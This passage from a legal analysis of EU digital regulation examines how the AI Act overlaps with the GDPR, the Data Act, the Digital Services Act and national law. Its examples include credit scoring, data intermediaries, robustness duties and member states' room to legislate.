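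Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. Private companies generally need one only if they provide public services or use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A bank that uses AI for credit scoring therefore has to identify which groups of people the system is likely to affect, how it might harm them, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

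A good data protection assessment would already include much of this, since the GDPR also refers to people's "rights and freedoms" in general. Article 27(4) therefore provides that where the earlier assessment meets one of these duties, the new assessment complements it. The bank need not repeat the work, but it has to add whatever is missing. For example, the bank may have shown that it collects only the data it needs and stores that data securely, but not asked whether the model will shut people with irregular incomes out of the market for ordinary loans.

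The two assessments also have different reporting rules. The bank must notify the market surveillance authority, normally the national financial supervisor, of the results of the fundamental rights assessment. The bank keeps the data protection assessment internally and consults the data protection authority only if a high risk remains despite its precautions. A shared document would save the bank work, but the two regulators might still read it with different concerns in mind.

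The AI Act partly offsets the vendor's knowledge advantage over the bank. Providers must supply instructions covering the system's characteristics, including its accuracy and known risks, and deployers must use this information for their data protection assessment. Under the GDPR alone, the bank would need to negotiate for this information in the contract.

### Explaining a refusal

If a bank turns down an applicant it has scored, the applicant's right to an explanation depends largely on how much the score influenced the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such a decision, for instance because a contract requires it, the applicant can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic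 involved".

In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the EU Court of Justice considered a credit agency that sold scores to lenders. The agency argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the agency would have no duty to explain the score and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated it. The bank in the example runs the model itself, so it has both roles. The Court's reasoning suggests that the bank could not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends, even if the system meets the AI Act's separate requirement that people be able to oversee it.

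*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be sufficient, but giving her a complex formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

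Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in one respect, since it also covers decisions in which a person has a real say.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of decision** | Solely automated, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | One that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, even with human judgement |
| **Who must explain** | The controller responsible for the automated decision | The deployer |
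| **What they must explain** | How the process used the person's data to reach the result | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| **Relation to other rights** | Applies in its own right | Applies only where EU law does not already provide the right |

An applicant whose loan officer considered the score together with an interview and several bank statements would therefore rely on Article 86. If the score effectively decided the application, the GDPR would apply instead. Article 86 may add little in consumer lending, because the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from November 2026, gives borrowers a right to an explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data.

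Whichever right applies, the bank writes the explanation, and it has an interest in avoiding a dispute. Sebastian Bordt, Finck, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg examined this problem in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). Post-hoc methods are attempts to explain why a finished model produced a particular result. With a complex model, different methods can give different answers, and often none is clearly correct. The bank chooses the method and its settings, so it can choose the explanation that is hardest to challenge. Bordt and colleagues concluded that these methods can't achieve the law's aims when the two sides' interests conflict, and that other mechanisms could often achieve them better.

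Their argument complicates the Court's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The bank could truthfully tell an applicant that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that a different postcode would have too. But the Court asked for the principles *actually applied*, not just a plausible account of them, and it gave authorities and courts a way to examine information that a company claims is secret. The bank would meet that standard most easily with a model simple enough to explain directly, such as a scorecard that adds points for income and repayment history.

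### How far the laws help each other

Regulators tend to stress that the two laws complement each other. At the conference Roccia reported on, Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, said that complying with the AI Act's transparency requirements can help an organisation show accountability under the GDPR. Geering replied that the aims differ, because transparency under the GDPR lets people exercise their rights, while for AI it can build trust in the technology.

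Both are right about the bank. The logs the AI Act requires could show exactly what the model did with a disputed application. But as the IAPP points out, such logs can also contain personal data and make it harder for people to exercise rights such as erasure. The laws work together best when one organisation has information that another needs, as with the vendor's instructions. They do less to correct the mismatch in responsibility. A refused applicant can use the GDPR against the bank and may complain about the vendor to a market surveillance authority, but the AI Act gives them no right to compensation from the vendor.

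The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. According to Roccia, these will cover transparency, risk assessment, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples, and may confirm that one document can serve as both the fundamental rights and the data protection impact assessment. Pažereckaitė said that an organisation that needs the first will most likely need the second, but the reverse is not always true. Guidelines can settle questions like these, but they can't make a vendor a controller under the GDPR.

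In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* that draft guidelines on how the two laws interact would go out for public consultation within months. In June, Roccia still expected the draft soon and thought the final version could follow by the end of the year. Pliauškaitė's review of November's digital policy news, published in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* on 3 December 2026, did not mention the guidelines.

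## 2023–2026: whether the EU's digital rulebook is coherent

The AI Act and the GDPR both restrict what companies may do, but since 2022 the EU has also passed laws meant to increase data sharing. Finck titled a 2024 book chapter "The Maturation of European Data Law: From Fundamental Rights to Economic Rights", according to the University of Tübingen. The laws' legal foundations reflect that shift. The GDPR rests on the EU's power to protect personal data, which the EU Charter treats as a fundamental right. The Data Governance Act and the Data Act rest on the power to build the internal market, and the Data Act gives companies as well as individuals a claim to data, whether or not it is personal. Streinz (2021), in *The Evolution of European Data Law*, likewise described a field that "gravitates around but transcends data protection law".

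Finck has also looked at how data law fits with policy outside the digital field. In *Access to Data for Environmental Purposes* (2023), Finck and Mueller examined how EU law affects the use of data to protect the environment. They complained that the Commission's environmental and digitalisation agendas rarely connected the two explicitly.

### Sharing data under two sets of rules

Carovano and Finck (2023), in *Regulating data intermediaries*, studied the Data Governance Act's impact on the EU's data economy. The Act covers, for example, a marketplace where farmers sell access to readings from their fields. Its operator must register with a public authority and can't use the readings for its own purposes, although it may offer to anonymise them, as *Reflections on the Data Governance Act* (2023) explains. If the operator breaks the rules, the authority can fine it or cancel the service.

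The idea is that farmers will share more data if the operator is neutral. In *Regulating Data Intermediaries*, Stähler (2024) counted 15 conditions for running such a service and approved of many, including those that stop an operator from locking in its customers. He objected to the duty to prevent unlawful access to *non-personal* data. No fundamental right protects such data, and another EU regulation aims to let it flow freely, so he feared that the duty would strengthen property-like control over it. He also found the definition of an intermediary unclear and the list of registered services modest. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal on data law would merge the Data Governance Act into the Data Act and make registration voluntary.

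The Data Act itself conflicts with the GDPR. For example, it lets a courier firm that leases a delivery van have the manufacturer send the van's data to an insurer. But the location records are also personal data about the drivers, so the GDPR and national law adopted under it take precedence (Data Act, text published by Osborne Clarke, 2025). The firm needs a legal ground for the transfer, and the insurer's use must be compatible with the original purpose. The Data Act also requires the insurer to use the data only as agreed with the firm and to delete it when it's no longer needed.

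The Data Act creates a right to obtain data but not a right to use it. This hardly matters for engine temperatures, but when data reveals how a driver behaves, a manufacturer that doesn't want to share it can cite the GDPR as a reason to refuse, sometimes correctly.

The two laws can also undercut each other. The Data Act doesn't let users send their data to "gatekeepers", the largest platform companies, which the EU regulates under its Digital Markets Act. The GDPR's right to data portability has no such exclusion, so a car owner may be able to use it to send a gatekeeper much of the same data. CERRE's *DMA Regulatory Interplays* (2026) calls for a structured strategy for overlaps between the Digital Markets Act and other EU laws, starting with clear guidance on how to interpret them.

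### One camera in two machines

A company might sell the same image-recognition component to a maker of industrial saws, which uses it to stop the blade when a hand comes near, and to a maker of surgical robots, which uses it to recognise blood vessels. If these systems are high-risk, Article 15 of the AI Act requires them to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) found legal shortcomings in this article and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk.

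Under Article 15 of the AI Act, robustness concerns errors and faults, such as glare from a new lamp that confuses a camera. Cybersecurity concerns outsiders' attempts to change how the system behaves, such as by putting manipulated images into its training data. Nolte and colleagues show that both require resilience against disruptions to performance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) refers readers to their analysis but uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working when people try to subvert its safeguards.

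Whether a problem is labelled an error or an attack matters because the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, whereas measures against attacks need only be appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Making a model harder to fool can also make it less accurate on ordinary images, and Article 15 has no rule for that trade-off. Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail, but *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) found major uncertainty about how precise they would be, and described the Act's provisions on robustness as "insufficiently specified".

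Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure but doesn't mention robustness. At that stage, the aim is largely to protect the model itself, for example from theft. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the emphasis shifts to resisting manipulation once a company puts the model into a system and markets it. If the robot's manufacturer built on such a model, it would have to ensure the model was robust, even though the model's developer had no matching duty.

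Nolte and colleagues also identified a mismatch between the AI Act and the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect networks and information systems, their users and other people affected by cyber threats. Article 15 of the AI Act treats it as a property of a product and focuses on attacks against the system. The paper describes the Article 15 duties as part of a patchwork that includes the rules on machinery, medical devices and health data.

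Lawmakers did reduce one overlap. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products, now the Cyber Resilience Act, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. But this doesn't cover robustness or accuracy, so how much a manufacturer still has to prove depends on the uncertain boundary between robustness and cybersecurity. The surgical robot can't benefit because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. It must satisfy the device rules on IT security and Article 15 of the AI Act separately. If its maker advertises that it works with electronic health records, the European Health Data Space regulation adds requirements on interoperability and logging.

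The July 2026 amendment took machinery, including the saw, out of most of the AI Act. A supplier that sells the same camera to a saw maker and a surgical robot maker will therefore have to document it under different laws, though there may be good reasons to treat the two products differently.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

The Digital Services Act and the AI Act use the term "systemic risk" differently. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or minors. In the AI Act, systemic risk comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of a general-purpose model, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, regardless of how many people use the model.

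A very large search engine with a built-in chatbot may require risk assessments under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Recital 118 of the AI Act therefore presumes that a company meets the corresponding AI Act duties by following the Digital Services Act's risk-management rules, unless significant systemic risks emerge that those rules don't cover. False answers about an election fit easily within the Digital Services Act assessment, but help with building a biological weapon does not, because that risk comes from what the model can do and would exist even without the search engine. The presumption will save work mostly when the risk comes from how a service spreads content.

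Article 2(5) of the AI Act preserves the Digital Services Act's liability protection for intermediaries, under which a host isn't liable for illegal material that users upload as long as it doesn't know about it and acts quickly once it does. If a user posts a defamatory deepfake, an AI label doesn't make the video lawful, and the platform still has to deal with complaints about it. Article 2(5) doesn't settle whether a search engine is protected when its own chatbot writes something defamatory. It may not be, since the hosting exemption covers information that users provide.

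Finck does not seem to have written separately on the link between the two laws. The University of Tübingen's list of her publications includes no article or chapter about it, although her commentary covers Article 2 as a whole.

### What the AI Act stops member states from doing

All these problems arise where two EU laws apply at once. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, covers the opposite situation, where the EU imposes few or no duties and national parliaments may not impose their own. The journal's announcement doesn't name an author, but this is very probably an article by Finck under a new title. The University of Tübingen lists a 2026 article by her in the same journal, "The Constitutional Dimension of AI Regulation in the EU", on how the Act affects the member states' powers. The journal, year and subject match, and Finck wrote about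 "imaginations" of the data controller in 2021. Neither the journal nor the university confirms that the two are the same article.

A "legal imagination" is the story people hold about what a law is and does, which can influence politicians and judges. According to the article, the AI Act's main effect is more likely to be displacing national power to regulate AI than imposing the detailed requirements that the usual story about it concerns. The Act takes over nearly the whole policy space for AI systems but imposes substantive duties on only a fraction of them, so it deregulates far more than it reregulates. The article calls this a "constitutional oddity". It doesn't oppose harmonisation, and it describes preventing 27 different sets of rules as the Act's real purpose, but it argues that a debate focused on the requirements misses this.

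The AI Act uses maximum harmonisation. The EU based it mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows the EU to align national laws for the sake of the internal market. Under Recital 1 of the Act, member states therefore may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation".

Suppose software ranks applicants for private flats by how well they are likely to look after the property. It infers its rankings from past tenancies, so it is an AI system. It doesn't assess creditworthiness or serve any other use listed in Annex III, so the Act's duty of human oversight doesn't apply. A country's parliament passes a law requiring a person to review every refusal.

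On the article's reading, the Act probably blocks this law, because the Act's lack of rules on the software would count as a decision to let it circulate freely. Article 95 supports that reading, since it requires member states to encourage *voluntary* codes under which providers of lower-risk systems adopt the high-risk requirements, including human oversight. Article 114 TFEU gives a state little room for such a law. After harmonisation, a state may introduce stricter rules only with the Commission's approval, and only on the basis of new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, for a problem specific to that state.

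The country could get round this by requiring landlords to give every rejected applicant a personal review, whatever tools they use, and defending the rule as ordinary tenancy law. That would be safer than a rule aimed at AI, though a court might still ask whether it restricts the software in practice. The GDPR already restricts landlords' use of fully automated refusals with significant effects, and often guarantees human intervention. The country could also press the Commission to add the use to Annex III, which the Commission may do if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Italy's 2025 AI law raises the same question about real software, because it allows lawyers and other professionals to use AI only in support of work that remains mainly human, and many of the tools they use are not high-risk.

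### How much power the states keep

The AI Act leaves room for national law in several places, including on some of the uses that people worry about most. Article 2(11) lets member states adopt rules that are more favourable to workers when employers use AI. Articles 5 and 26 let them adopt stricter laws on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places.

| System | Human oversight under the AI Act | Room for a stricter national rule |
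|---|---|---|
| Ranking of applicants for private flats | Not required | Probably none, if the rule targets AI |
| Software that assigns employees' tasks | Required if it relies on their behaviour or personal traits | Yes, if the rule favours workers |
| Live facial recognition by police | Required, and normally two people must verify a match | Yes, including a complete ban |
| Points formula written entirely by hand | Not required, because it isn't an AI system | Yes, within the EU's general free-movement rules |
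| Software used only for military purposes | Not required, because the Act doesn't apply | Yes |

These exceptions are consistent with the article's account of the law, since stricter rules for workers would need no authorisation if states had kept a general power to make them. But they weaken its claim about scale. Most AI systems outside the high-risk class are ones that few parliaments want to regulate, such as spam filters, so counting systems overstates the loss. The loss is real for uses that matter to people but aren't on the EU's list, such as choosing tenants. Oddly, a country also has more freedom to regulate a crude formula than a learned model that does the same job less transparently (fourth row of the table).

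Melanie Fink, who has written with Finck on automation in public administration, explains in *The Hidden Reach of the EU AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the EU Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. An AI Act provision that regulates what a national authority does can therefore make the Charter apply as well.

Her example is an authority that uses AI profiles to find students who may have committed loan fraud, then inspects their homes and perhaps demands the money back. The Act requires the authority to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, assign someone to oversee it and explain its role in the decision. When the authority gives that explanation, it must also respect the EU principles of good administration, including the right to be heard, and offer an effective remedy. National law probably still governs whether the home inspection was a disproportionate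 intrusion, because the Act mainly regulates how the authority uses the AI, not the substance of its decisions.

This counts against describing the Act as mainly deregulatory, at least for public bodies. The student gains procedural rights that aren't in the Act's list of requirements, though Fink notes that the practical difference will be small where national law already provides them. But the Charter applies through the Act only where the Act imposes a specific duty. The rejected tenant gains nothing because the Act imposes no such duty on the software involved. The states lose the power to regulate some systems, and for others the EU Court of Justice gains a say over how their authorities behave.

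### Rival diagnoses and the 2026 amendment

In a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, law professor Philipp Hacker found that the AI Act is poorly coordinated with other digital law and with sector-specific law. The foundation warns that inconsistencies, overlaps and ambiguities could hamper the Act's introduction and create legal uncertainty. A study published by the European Parliament in October 2025 mapped overlaps and gaps between the Act and laws such as the GDPR, the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. A surgical robot, for example, is subject to several sets of security rules.

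Some of the trouble may be temporary, such as the slow progress on standards, guidelines and interpretations that work across sectors, which Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes. Better coordination with other laws wouldn't remove a deeper problem within the Act, which Almada and Petit (2025) identify in *The EU AI Act*. The Act combines product-safety law with fundamental-rights protection, and they argue that this combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions. A manufacturer can test whether a saw stops in time, but no comparable test establishes how much unfairness in a hiring tool is acceptable.

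Hacker's diagnosis and the pre-emption argument can both be right, because they concern different systems. But their remedies can conflict. Companies that complain of overlap usually want one set of rules for the whole EU, and the more fully the EU harmonises the rules, the less member states can do about whatever those rules leave out.

The Digital Omnibus treated incoherence mainly as a burden on business. Its proposal on data law includes a single entry point for reporting security incidents under several laws. The AI amendment dealt with overlap sector by sector, so machinery got an exemption while medical devices remain under both the AI Act and medical device law. Moving a saw's AI requirements into machinery law doesn't return power over them to member states, because the EU harmonises machinery law too.

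The delay to the high-risk duties may widen the imbalance that *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* describes. The Act's general provisions already apply but the duties for the uses in Annex III do not, and it is unclear how far member states may legislate in the meantime. The gap is fairly small for consumer credit, because EU credit law separately gives borrowers a right to human intervention. It is wider for software that marks exams, even though member states otherwise run their own schools.
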